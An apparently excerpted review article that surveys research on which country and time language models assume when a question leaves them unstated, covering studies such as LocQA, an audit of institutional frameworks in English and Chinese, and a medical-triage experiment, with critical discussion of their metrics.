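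The five models that knew about the reform did much better, which suggests that prior knowledge helps a model choose between conflicting documents. They also differed from the small models in size or developer, so knowledge may not be the only reason. Some questions in this test stated a date or mentioned the reform, so the figures don't only measure how well retrieval works on undated questions.

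With live search, the system also has to find the right page. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested search agents, models that can run searches and open web pages over several steps. Their 320 Chinese questions are about facts that change daily, weekly or monthly, and use phrases such as "tomorrow" or "the past three days" instead of dates. A program fetches the correct answer from a chosen website at the time of the test, so the answers don't go out of date.

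Even with the current time in their system prompts, the best agents averaged only about 46% correct. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so this score isn't a limit on current systems. Problems finding information caused 45% of the errors. In 20% of failures, the agent relied on search-result snippets without opening the page.

Zhou and colleagues also found that agents often treated a date from an earlier search step as the current time in later ones. For example, one question asks for the average temperature over the past three days in the city that hosted a particular 2025 summit. The agent first has to find the summit, which gives it a city and an old date. If it then treated that date as the present, it would look up the weather around the summit, even though its system prompt contains today's date.

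## Which country do models assume when none is named?

A model that has today's date may still lack the user's location. Unless it asks or covers several countries, it has to assume one, and the evidence suggests this is mainly the United States. How strong that default appears depends on what researchers count as an American answer.

Zhang and Choi's 2021 evidence of an American default did not separate which country a system assumed from how much information it had about that country. Mor-Lan and colleagues designed their dataset, LocQA, to measure the assumption more directly. They asked questions in 12 languages, including Hebrew and Japanese, and checked whether each reply contained the answer for the United States.

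### The questions and the countries

LocQA has 44 questions about laws, holidays, public life and language, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", "What is the national currency?" and "What is the common format for dates?" The team chose facts that seldom change, so that differences between answers would mostly reflect place.

Bilingual annotators translated the questions without narrowing them to one country. In Hebrew, for example, they had to use the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's. They then looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language:

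| Language | Countries |
|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 20, including the United States |
| **English, French** | 7 each |
| **German** | 3 |
| **Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese** | 2 each |
| **Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese** | 1 each |

This gives 49 locales and 2,156 answers (44 × 49). The United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages, so the dataset covers 46 countries. The English list leaves out India and Nigeria, where millions use English, mostly as a second language.

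The team put the questions to 32 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Each model received only the question, with no instructions or examples, so the results don't describe chatbots whose software supplies the user's location.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the replies. For each reply, it received the US answer and the answers for the language's own countries, and listed those that the reply presented as correct. People agreed with 92% of the 80 judgments they checked. A second grader, GPT-5-mini, gave almost the same US scores (correlation 0.99).

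### How the US score works

Some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. Mor-Lan and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the frequency of US answers expected from such matches. For each language,

global bias = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*q*) − (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*q*).

Here *n* is the number of questions. *I*(*q*) is 1 if the reply to question *q* includes the US answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *s*(*q*) is the share of the language's countries where the US answer is also correct. The average of *I*(*q*) is the observed frequency of US answers. The average of *s*(*q*) is the frequency expected from a model that picks one of the language's countries at random and answers correctly for it.

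Each question therefore adds 1 − *s* to the total when the reply includes the US answer and −*s* when it doesn't. Take "What is the national emergency phone number?" in Spanish. The American number, 911, is also the general or police number in most Spanish-speaking countries. Counting the United States, it applies in about 14 of the 20 on the list, so *s* is 0.7. (This count uses current phone numbers, and the dataset's may differ slightly.) In Japan, the numbers are 110 and 119, so *s* is 0. With some invented replies, the contributions are:

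| Language | Reply | *I* | *s* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | "911" | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| **Spanish** | "112" | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| **Japanese** | "110 for police, 119 for an ambulance" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Japanese** | "110 or 119 in Japan, 911 in the United States" | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The team calculated the score for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results so that Spanish, with its 20 countries, would not dominate.

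### How often US answers appeared

The models included the US answer in 50% of their outputs, compared with an expected 26%, so their average global bias was 0.24. That is about a third of the maximum of 0.74, which a model would score if it included the US answer in every reply. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4, which included the US answer in about 68% of its replies.

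US scores vary partly because some models give concrete answers more often than others. In 18.2% of replies, the grader found neither the US answer nor a local one, for example because the model declined to answer or named no specific value. This share ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and models that gave concrete answers more often had higher US scores (correlation 0.80). When the team left out the replies without a recognised answer, the ranking of the models stayed similar (rank correlation 0.81). A low score is still ambiguous, because a model can get one by rarely giving a concrete answer.

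The total of 50% also combines replies that affect users very differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted them into five types:

| Type | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion: US answer added to a correct local one** | 17.5% | Korean: phone codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| **Selection: US-aligned answer preferred to other valid ones** | 8.7% | Spanish: "911" |
| **Erasure: US answer replaces the local one** | 6.5% | French: the US Constitution, signed in 1787 |
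| **Framing: local answer explained by contrast with the US** | 1.4% | Spanish: verb forms compared with English |
| **Overlap: US answer is also the local one** | About 16% | Indonesian: a drinking age of 21 |

The 16% is what remains of the 50% after subtracting the other four types.

About one reply in 15 (6.5%) gave an American fact in place of the local one, which is the clearest evidence of an American default that harms the user. For example, a French speaker who asks when the constitution was signed might be told about Philadelphia in 1787 instead of about France, Belgium or Haiti.

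Intrusion is a milder problem. The Korean reply in the table began with a note that the answer depended on the user's location, then gave the correct code for Korea along with codes for other countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues call such additions gratuitous because nothing in the question concerns the United States. That is a fair objection to the style, but the user still gets the right code, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would need the American one. Just over half of the non-coincidental US answers came with a correct local answer.

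### When an American answer is not only American

A reply can include the US answer without assuming the United States. Google Research's published *LocQA* dataset gives Monday as the first workday in the United States, Britain and Canada, and Sunday in Israel. If a model answers "Monday" to the question in Hebrew, that answer adds a full point to the model's US total before averaging, even though the model may have assumed the workweek that most of the world follows. A question about stop signs in Japanese raises the same problem, because stop signs are triangular in Japan and octagonal in most other countries.

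The formula corrects for matches only among countries that share the language of the question, so the global score combines a preference for American facts with a preference for widespread ones.

The Spanish "911" in the table of types has a similar weakness. Mor-Lan and colleagues classify it as a preference for the US-aligned option because the number is correct in Mexico but not in Spain. But a model that assumed Mexico, Argentina or Peru would give the same answer. The 8.7% for selection is therefore an upper limit on how often models chose the American option because it was American.

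Lists of answers distort the Spanish score even more. The United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries in LocQA, so a model that always listed the correct answer for all 20 would include the US answer every time and get the highest possible US score for Spanish. Italian, Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew are a cleaner test because each has only one country in the dataset, and it isn't the United States.

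Even there, the score uses language to infer where the asker is. A Japanese speaker living in California may well want the American answer. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of English and Chinese questions, advises against treating language as a direct sign of jurisdiction.

Even with these objections, US answers appear far more often than matches among a language's own countries would explain. This doesn't show that models assume the United States in half of their replies, or in the 24% left after subtracting the expected frequency. The American share would be less remarkable if the same replies contained British, German or Chinese answers nearly as often. The grader couldn't record those answers because it received only the US answer and those for the language's own countries.

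### Differences between topics

The US score also varies by topic. The last column below shows each score as a share of the highest possible score for that topic, which is 100% minus the expected frequency.

| | US answers observed | Expected | Difference (points) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State and country** | 40.6% | 10.3% | 30 | 34% |
| **Language** | 68.8% | 45.5% | 23 | 43% |
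| **Holidays and calendar** | 66.6% | 47.2% | 19 | 37% |
| **Leisure and culture** | 38.2% | 31.1% | 7 | 10% |
| **Law** | 58.9% | 53.8% | 5 | 11% |

The low figure for law is weak evidence about legal questions in general. The category contains only a few questions, about topics such as jaywalking and pepper spray, and yes-or-no answers often match the American one by coincidence. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and driving licences fall under "state and country" instead, which had the largest difference.

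Some questions in that category also suit the United States better than other countries. One asks when the declaration of independence was signed. France and Japan have no founding document of that name, so a model asked in French or Japanese could reasonably take the phrase to mean the American one. The dataset allows "not applicable" as an answer, but a person might also mention 1776. Such wording probably raises the US score, though it can't explain American answers about phone codes or currencies.

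### Which country wins within a language?

The global score leaves out English, for which the United States is one of the valid choices. For languages with several countries, Mor-Lan and colleagues used a second measure. For a country *c*,

regional bias(*c*) = observed share(*c*) ÷ expected share(*c*).

The observed share for a country *c* is the number of questions for which a model's reply includes *c*'s answer, divided by the total of these counts for all the language's countries. For the expected share, *c* is counted once for every country that has the same answer, including *c* itself, and the count is again divided by the total. The model favours a country if the ratio of observed to expected share is above 1 and neglects it if the ratio is below 1.

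The German question about the national currency shows how this works. Germany and Austria use the euro and Switzerland uses the franc. The expected counts are 2 for Germany, 2 for Austria and 1 for Switzerland, so the expected shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. If the model replies "the euro", the observed shares are 50%, 50% and 0%. For this one question, the ratios for different replies are:

| Reply | Germany | Austria | Switzerland |
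|---|---|---|---|
| **The euro** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| **The franc** | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Both, with their countries** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

A model that picked one of the three countries at random would answer "the euro" two times in three. Over many replies, its counts would match the expected shares, so all three ratios would be 1. The real scores are less extreme than those in the table because the team adds up the counts for all the questions before dividing. In English, the United States scored above 1, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia scored below 1. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali scored below 1. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over countries such as Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

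Replies that list several countries' answers distort this measure too. In the table, a reply that correctly covers all three countries appears to favour Switzerland, because the Swiss answer is the unusual one. Spain's emergency number, 112, is similarly unusual among Spanish-speaking countries. Such replies may therefore explain part of the high ratios for Spain and the United States, but they wouldn't explain a preference for one country in replies that give only one answer.

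### Is it a bias to assume the largest country?

Both measures give equal weight to every country that shares a language, whatever its population, so a model that picks among those countries at random would get the neutral result. Mor-Lan and colleagues chose this baseline because they were interested in fairness between countries. If a model always assumes the largest country, people in the smaller ones always get the wrong answer when the facts differ.

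However, choosing a country at random would serve users badly when a model has to give a single answer. About 95% of the people in Brazil and Portugal live in Brazil. If questions in Portuguese came from the two countries in proportion to their populations, and the correct answers differed, a model that always answered for Brazil would be right about 95% of the time, and one that chose at random would be right half the time. Only the random model would count as unbiased by this measure. The measure shows which countries lose out, but an ideal system wouldn't necessarily score 1 for all of them.

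The team found that countries with more speakers tended to have higher ratios. A curve based on the logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries (*R*² = 0.41), while a straight line based on the number itself explained 14%. On the fitted curve, a country with ten times as many speakers had a ratio only 0.19 higher.

The study describes models as "demographic probability engines", which suggests a closer match to population than these figures show. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, but its predicted ratio would be only about 0.25 higher. A model that guessed in proportion to population would favour Brazil far more than that on questions where the two countries' answers differ. More than half of the variation also has other causes, such as a country's wealth or how much its people publish online.

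The comparison is also weak because the fitted curve uses a country's total number of speakers, while its ratio depends on which other countries share its language. A country with ten million speakers may have the most speakers of one language but only a small part of the total for another. A country's share of its language's speakers might predict the ratios better.

### What instruction tuning changes

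Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to find out whether instruction tuning affects which country a model assumes. They began every prompt with examples, as Zhao and colleagues did in their test of base models. The examples were three questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as which planet is closest to the Sun.

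In every model family, the tuned version had the higher US score. It usually also had less regional bias, meaning its answers were spread more evenly among the countries sharing a language. The team calls this combination a "Cultural Alignment Tax".

Their explanation is that base models tend to give one local answer, while tuned models cover several places to be helpful. Models whose number of valid answers per question rose more with tuning also had larger increases in their US score, with a correlation of 0.95. The link between longer lists and lower regional bias was much weaker, at 0.47. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time.

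Some of the 0.95 comes from how the score works. Suppose a base model answers the Japanese question about the emergency number with "110", and its tuned version answers "110 in Japan, 911 in the United States, 112 in the European Union". The second reply scores a full point higher, but the tuned model has stopped relying on a single country rather than switched its assumption from Japan to the United States.

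Mor-Lan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the lists aren't neutral because models repeatedly choose the United States for comparison. A French speaker in Mali may see the French and American answers but never Mali's. This is a reasonable complaint about which countries are mentioned. But the grader wouldn't have recorded the European number in the example above, so we can't establish from the score that models mention the United States more often than other foreign countries.

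The evidence indicates that instruction tuning makes models mention US answers more often, largely because they mention more answers overall, but it doesn't establish that tuning strengthens an American default. To show that tuning makes models replace local facts with American ones, researchers would need to compare how often the base and tuned versions give only the US answer.

Larger models also had higher US scores, both before and after tuning. The team suggests that models default to American facts more as they become more capable, but larger models may instead know more of those facts. A small model that assumes the United States but gives the wrong date for the US constitution doesn't add to the score, so the score still partly depends on knowledge as well as assumptions, as SituatedQA's did.

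### Naming the country

A model might give an American answer because it doesn't know the local one. To examine this, Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the country stated, in prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They checked whether the model gave the right local answer and, when it didn't, whether it gave the American one.

More accurate models tended to make a larger share of their errors by giving the US answer. The correlation was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly. The team concludes that models don't favor the US answer only because they lack knowledge, and that this preference won't disappear as models improve.

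This is a result about the share of errors, and stronger models make fewer errors. With invented figures for 100 questions:

| | Correct | Errors | Share of errors that are US answers | US errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | 60 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| **Stronger model** | 90 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

American answers make up three times as large a share of the stronger model's errors as of the weaker model's, but the stronger model gives fewer of them overall. Users who name their country may therefore get fewer American answers from a better model. The result still suggests that the preference for American answers is persistent, because it can affect answers even when the prompt makes the country clear.

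In an earlier test, models also had knowledge that they didn't use by default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did better when an English question named the culture than when the question was in the local language and named no culture. The gap appeared larger in smaller models. The models that gave an old office-holder's name until a question included a date showed the same pattern.

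### Other signs of an American default

Two studies with different methods also suggest that models assume the United States. *LUCid* (2026), which tests how well assistants use what they know about a person, includes questions that depend on location. When models had no information about the user, most of their replies assumed a Western setting, and few acknowledged that the location was unclear. This analysis groups the United States with other Western countries, so it can't show how much of the default is specifically American.

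*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) infers which country a model assumes by checking whether its answer changes when the question names one. The researchers gave a model descriptions of medical cases and measured how often it recommended going to an emergency room, then added a sentence placing the patient in the United States. In English, the share of replies recommending the emergency room rose from 30% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the five other languages, it rose by 47 to 77 percentage points. This is what we would expect if the model already assumed an American patient when the question was in English.

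The English result rests on 30 replies in each condition, so allowing for chance, the true change could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 34-point rise. The inference also requires that naming a different country would change the English answers. If location had no effect on those answers, adding the United States would make no difference either.

The default may come from the training data. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found that American spellings and words outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining datasets and all 21 post-training datasets they examined.

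## Does the language of the question decide which country's facts are given?

The language of a question strongly affects which country a model answers for, but it isn't the only factor. In a 2026 audit, when models answered a question in Chinese for a single country, that country was nearly always China, even if an American company had developed the model. Questions in English more often produced general answers or comparisons between countries. The United States became the usual choice only when the researchers told the models to give a single answer.

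### An audit of legal and administrative topics

For their audit, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh wrote 60 short phrases about public rules and services, each in English and Mandarin Chinese. None named a country. Examples include "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave the phrases to four models from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

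Each model answered every phrase under three conditions: with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to "give only one answer". This produced 2,520 responses (60 × 2 × 7 × 3).

A bilingual annotator read all of them and recorded which country's rules each one mainly described. A response that mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it didn't name the country. The results for the first and third conditions, in percent, were:

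| | Language | US | China | Other country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No added prompt, US-developed** | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| **No added prompt, China-developed** | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| **One answer only, US-developed** | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
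| | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| **One answer only, China-developed** | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

With no added prompt, US-developed models described American rules for 29.2% of the English phrases and Chinese rules for 42.9% of the Chinese ones. For China-developed models, the figures were 16.1% and 61.7%. The language mattered much more than the developer's country. US-developed models almost never described American rules in Chinese, and China-developed models seldom described Chinese rules in English.

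All seven models showed this pattern under all three conditions, so its direction is well established. Its size is less certain because the models differed widely. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 described American rules for 25% of the English phrases and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

The audit found almost no American rules in Chinese-language responses, which seems to conflict with LocQA, where US answers were common in languages other than English. But LocQA counted any mention of the US answer, while the audit recorded only the country that a response was mainly about.

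### What happens when a model must choose

When the researchers asked for one answer, the seven models chose the United States for 74.5% of the English phrases and China for 53.3% of the Chinese ones, pooled across models. Without an added prompt, the pooled figures, calculated from the published percentages, were 23.6% and 51.0%. Asking for one answer roughly tripled the American share in English but hardly changed the Chinese share in Chinese.

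The forced condition is useful because a response that compares five countries, or describes none in particular, doesn't show which country the model would choose if it could give only one. Without an added prompt, about 72% of English responses were of these two kinds. With the instruction to give one answer, comparisons almost disappeared, and most English responses described American rules.

The 74.5% doesn't show what people usually receive, because few users tell a chatbot to give only one answer. The instruction to be helpful and concise is closer to an ordinary chatbot's system prompt, and with that instruction the models described American rules for about 25% of the English phrases and Chinese rules for about 45% of the Chinese ones. A product with room for only one short answer, such as a voice assistant, may behave more like the models did when forced to give one answer.

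Forcing a model to choose a country does more than reveal a choice it had already made. For US-developed models, it raised the share of English responses about some third country, such as Britain or India, from 0.8% to 21.2%. In Chinese, over 40% of forced responses were still about no particular country. Among forced responses about a single country, Chinese was the stronger cue, with 94% of Chinese responses about China and 82% of English responses about the United States.

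Wang and Suresh suggest the difference may come from the training data. English text about taxes or courts covers many countries, the United States more than most, while Chinese text on these subjects may be mostly about mainland China. They didn't test this explanation, and they list later training and hidden instructions from the companies as other possible causes.

### How far the audit's results extend

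The phrases resemble encyclopaedia headings more than questions. A general overview could answer "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", but a person is more likely to ask "What is the minimum wage?", and the answer to that is a number that depends on the country. The audit may therefore understate how often models answer for a single country in ordinary use. Wang and Suresh present the phrases as a way to expose defaults, not as a sample of what people ask.

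Besides differing in language, the two versions contain small clues to a place, even though the researchers had removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. The Chinese phrases use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Two of the English phrases contain the American spelling "labor", and "labor unions" would be "trade unions" in Britain. A test with traditional characters or British spelling would show how much such clues matter.

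One person labelled all the responses. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83% of them, or 0.78 after correcting for chance. This agreement is high enough to trust differences of 40 points between languages, but not differences of a few points between models. The audit covered only two languages and didn't test whether users notice or act on an answer for the wrong country.

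### The same symptoms in six languages

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Qi Han Wong found that naming the United States made a model clearly more likely to recommend the emergency room in every language tested except English. In English, the model may already have assumed the patient was American, or location may not have affected its advice at all.

Wong ruled out the second explanation by placing the English-speaking patient in other countries. The model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the patient was a 38-year-old with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can have a minor or a serious cause, so either an emergency room or a doctor's appointment could be a reasonable recommendation. Each percentage below is the share of 30 runs in which the model recommended the emergency room:

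| Language | No location | United States named | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | 20.0% | 96.7% | +76.7 |
| **Hindi** | 0.0% | 73.3% | +73.3 |
| **Arabic** | 30.0% | 90.0% | +60.0 |
| **Spanish** | 13.3% | 70.0% | +56.7 |
| **Japanese** | 0.0% | 46.7% | +46.7 |
| **English** | 30.0% | 40.0% | +10.0 |

When the English prompt placed the patient in Mumbai, the rate fell from 30% to zero. With Tokyo, it fell to 6.7%, a barely statistically significant difference. Since location could affect the English advice, it is more plausible that the rate changed little when Wong named the United States because the advice already assumed an American patient.

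A poor understanding of the symptoms doesn't seem to explain the differences between languages. The model rated their severity at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language. When Wong had it translate the Japanese description into English before giving advice, it recommended the emergency room in 36.7% of runs, about as often as it did for the original English description.

The evidence for an assumed location is still indirect, because the model didn't name a country in its reasoning. Even with the United States named, the rates across the six languages ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. They should have been similar if language affected the advice only through the assumed country, so language, or some difference in wording between the versions, must have affected the advice in another way too.

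The test also covers only one model and one set of symptoms. Repeating a prompt 30 times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but not whether the pattern holds for chest pain or a sick child. Wong had no doctors' recommendations to compare with the model's, so the study doesn't show which advice was better for the patient.

### Naming a country and implying it

A model may give a country's facts when the question names the country, but not when the question is merely written in that country's language. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues tested this in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* by comparing, for example, questions in Turkish with English questions that mention Turkey. Pumpkins are usually green in Japan, but GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and "green" only when asked about pumpkins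 in Japan.

They call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. For Turkish, it is

gap = P(correct answer to an English question that begins "I live in Turkey") − P(correct answer to the same question in Turkish, with no country named).

Each test question offered two answers, one American and one from a country where people speak the question's language. One was "In which city do I most likely live?", with Chicago and Istanbul as the answers. Others were about names, food, customs and laws. The languages were English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali.

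For most of the seven models, the gap was above 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B, and it reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Part of GPT-4o's gap came from refusals. When no country was stated, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities, which is reasonable because answering would have meant guessing where the user lived.

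With two options, guessing gives a score of 50%. For Gemma 2 9B, language alone was only slightly better than that:

| Country | Language only | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| **Bangladesh** | 62% | 88% |
| **United States** | 60% | 90% |
| **France** | 60% | 90% |
| **Turkey** | 56% | 91% |
| **Russia** | 55% | 86% |

The American row shows that this model didn't reliably treat English as a sign of the United States either. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect this is because people use English all over the world.

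When the team put just one word from the culture before the question, such as the name of a local dish, currency or city, the gap became much smaller in all the models and languages. Real questions often contain a word like this, so the study's results probably overstate how often language is the only clue.

The team also tested how Gemma 2 9B uses the two kinds of clue, the question's language and a named country. While the model processed an English question, they replaced its internal values at one layer with those from the Russian version, then checked whether it became more likely to choose the Russian answer. They did the same with versions that named a country. Both clues affected the answer in the same layers, roughly 23 to 30 of the model's 42, so the model seems to process them in a similar way. Language had a weaker effect than a named country.

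When the prompt named the country where the user lived, the models' stories and other open-ended texts became more similar to each other and more stereotypical. This matters less for a question about the voting age, which has one correct answer for each country.

### Effects of language when the country is known

The gap depends partly on how well a model identifies the country, but also on how well it handles each language. It compares an English question with one in another language, and most models are better at English. Language can also affect which facts a model recalls, even when it knows which country the question is about.

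Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated these two effects for 13 languages and about 80 models. They used exam-style questions of two kinds, general ones and ones about a particular country, and asked each in English and in the local language. The questions about a country named it, so the models didn't have to guess. For each kind, the team estimated how much better or worse a model did in the local language, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. They then calculated

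knowledge advantage = local-language gap on questions about the country − local-language gap on general questions.

If a model answers questions correctly half the time in English, the French averages imply that in French it would get about 41% of general questions right and about 60% of questions about France. The model is worse at French than at English, but it answers questions about France better in French. The knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of cases across the languages and models shown in the main results.

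Translation may explain part of this result. Others had translated the general questions from an English test into the local languages, while Zhang and colleagues translated the questions about each country from the local language into English. If translation makes any question slightly harder, the general questions would be easier in English and the local ones would be easier in the local language, which is the pattern they found. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, but the remaining translations could still have small flaws.

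The language of a prompt can also change the values a model expresses when the country stays the same. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English and in a user's native language, with the same country stated in both. In the native language, Claude's answers were more collectivist, while Gemini's put more weight on personal autonomy. A model that answers differently in two languages has therefore not necessarily assumed two different countries.

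A model can give a worse answer in Spanish than in English even when it has the right location. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on questions about voting in ten American states, asked in English and Spanish, with the location of each query set to the relevant state. The answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English but 55% in Spanish. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from incomplete or unclear answers, such as those that left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The study didn't measure whether any answers were about another country.

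### Is language fair evidence of place?

The best argument for using language to choose the country is that it is often a good clue to where the user lives, and sometimes the only one. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, so a model that gives Japan's facts when asked in Japanese will usually be right. A model that ignored the language would give many of these people American facts or a long list of answers for different countries.

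Some evidence suggests that language can be a strong cue. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tested models on taarof, an Iranian form of politeness in which, for example, people may refuse an offer they intend to accept. Asking in Persian instead of English raised accuracy by 11 to 33 points. Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models. But the situations themselves may have suggested Iran, and Persian may have helped the models recall Iranian customs, as in the exam questions, so the result does not show that language helps by identifying the country.

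A question's language is better evidence of the asker's country when most of the language's users live in one country. Most people who use English live outside the United States, although most native speakers live there. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. Spanish is even weaker evidence, because no country has a majority of its speakers.

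The relevant people are also the users of a particular product, not everyone who speaks the language. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have not officially offered their chatbots in mainland China, so many people who write to them in Chinese probably live in Taiwan, Singapore, the United States or elsewhere. Yet the American models in the audit chose China in almost every Chinese-language response that settled on one country. A company could check this assumption against its records of where its users are.

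Language misleads most clearly when the person asking is a migrant. About 42 million people speak Spanish at home in the United States, according to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*. Before the 2024 presidential election, Proof News reporters and their partners asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, in both English and Spanish. In Spanish, the models often answered for Latin America or Spain. When asked in Spanish what it means to be a "federal only" voter, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico. The term refers to Arizonans who haven't proved their citizenship and can vote only in federal elections.

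Those models are now old, and Proof News doesn't report how many answers were for the wrong country. The example still shows how a question's language can outweigh better evidence of which country it is about. "Federal only" is an unusual phrase with a specific meaning in Arizona, and it should have counted for more than the question being in Spanish. Translation may have made the phrase harder to recognise.

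Migrants may name the country themselves because they know that their language suggests another one. If many do, the questions that don't name a country come mostly from people in the country their language suggests, and language is better evidence of location than one would estimate from population figures. None of these studies measured how often migrants do this. Someone who has lived in Germany for ten years may be no more likely to write "in Germany" in a Turkish question than in a German one.

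A default based on language, like one that always assumes the largest country, repeatedly gives wrong answers to the same people. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may get the Chinese rules, and the same may happen with pensions, tenancy and sick pay. Wang and Suresh point out that people who are new to a country's institutions are also less able to recognise an answer that doesn't apply there. They recommend that a system ask for the country or state which one its answer covers. For the date format or the first day of the week, a wrong guess does so little harm that language may be all the evidence a model needs.

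## Do answers say which time or place they assume?

Any single answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" relies on a country. Readers elsewhere can tell that the figure doesn't apply to them only if the answer mentions that country. A model can reply in four ways:

| | Reply | What a reader in Japan can tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | "The legal drinking age is 21." | Nothing suggests that the figure is for another country |
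| **Stated** | "In the United States, it is 21." | The figure is for another country |
| **Several countries** | "It is 21 in the United States, 20 in Japan and 18 in France." | The age in Japan is 20 |
| **Asking** | "Which country are you asking about?" | The answer depends on the country |

Both replies give the same fact, but the first relies on a silent assumption and the second on a stated one. The same choice exists for time, where a phrase such as "as of 2026" states the assumed year. A model can also combine the types, for example by giving the American age and then asking where the user lives.

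### How often models do each

Most studies of default contexts record which country or year an answer fits, but not whether the answer mentions it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* doesn't separate responses that name a country from those that only imply one, and it has no label for responses that ask which country the user means. It reports that about 46% of English responses with no added prompt compared several countries. In LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues recorded which countries' answers appeared in a reply, but not whether the reply named the countries.

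Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, came closer to a count of stated assumptions. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models answered the shortened questions, giving 710 replies:

| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked for the missing information or gave no answer** | 239 | 33.7% |
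| **Answered, and stated an assumption or noted the gap** | 27 | 3.8% |
| **Answered without doing either** | 444 | 62.5% |

In about 94% of their answers, the models did not state which time or place they assumed. The researchers found the 27 exceptions by searching for particular wordings, so they may have missed some.

These rates may not apply to missing times and places. Models probably ask which country is meant less often than they ask who "this chief" is, because "What is the legal drinking age?" looks complete, while "this chief" obviously refers to someone the question hasn't identified. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged the models from adding a qualifier.

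Expressions of doubt didn't reveal the guesses either. Words such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27% of wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22% of wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Such words also don't show which chief, country or year the model assumed.

Newer models also tend to answer immediately. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ambiguous Google queries from AmbigQA. Each question had one intended reading, and a simulated user corrected the model whenever it assumed another. Without guidance about ambiguity, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an average of 0.88 corrections per conversation, and GPT-5.4 needed 0.81.

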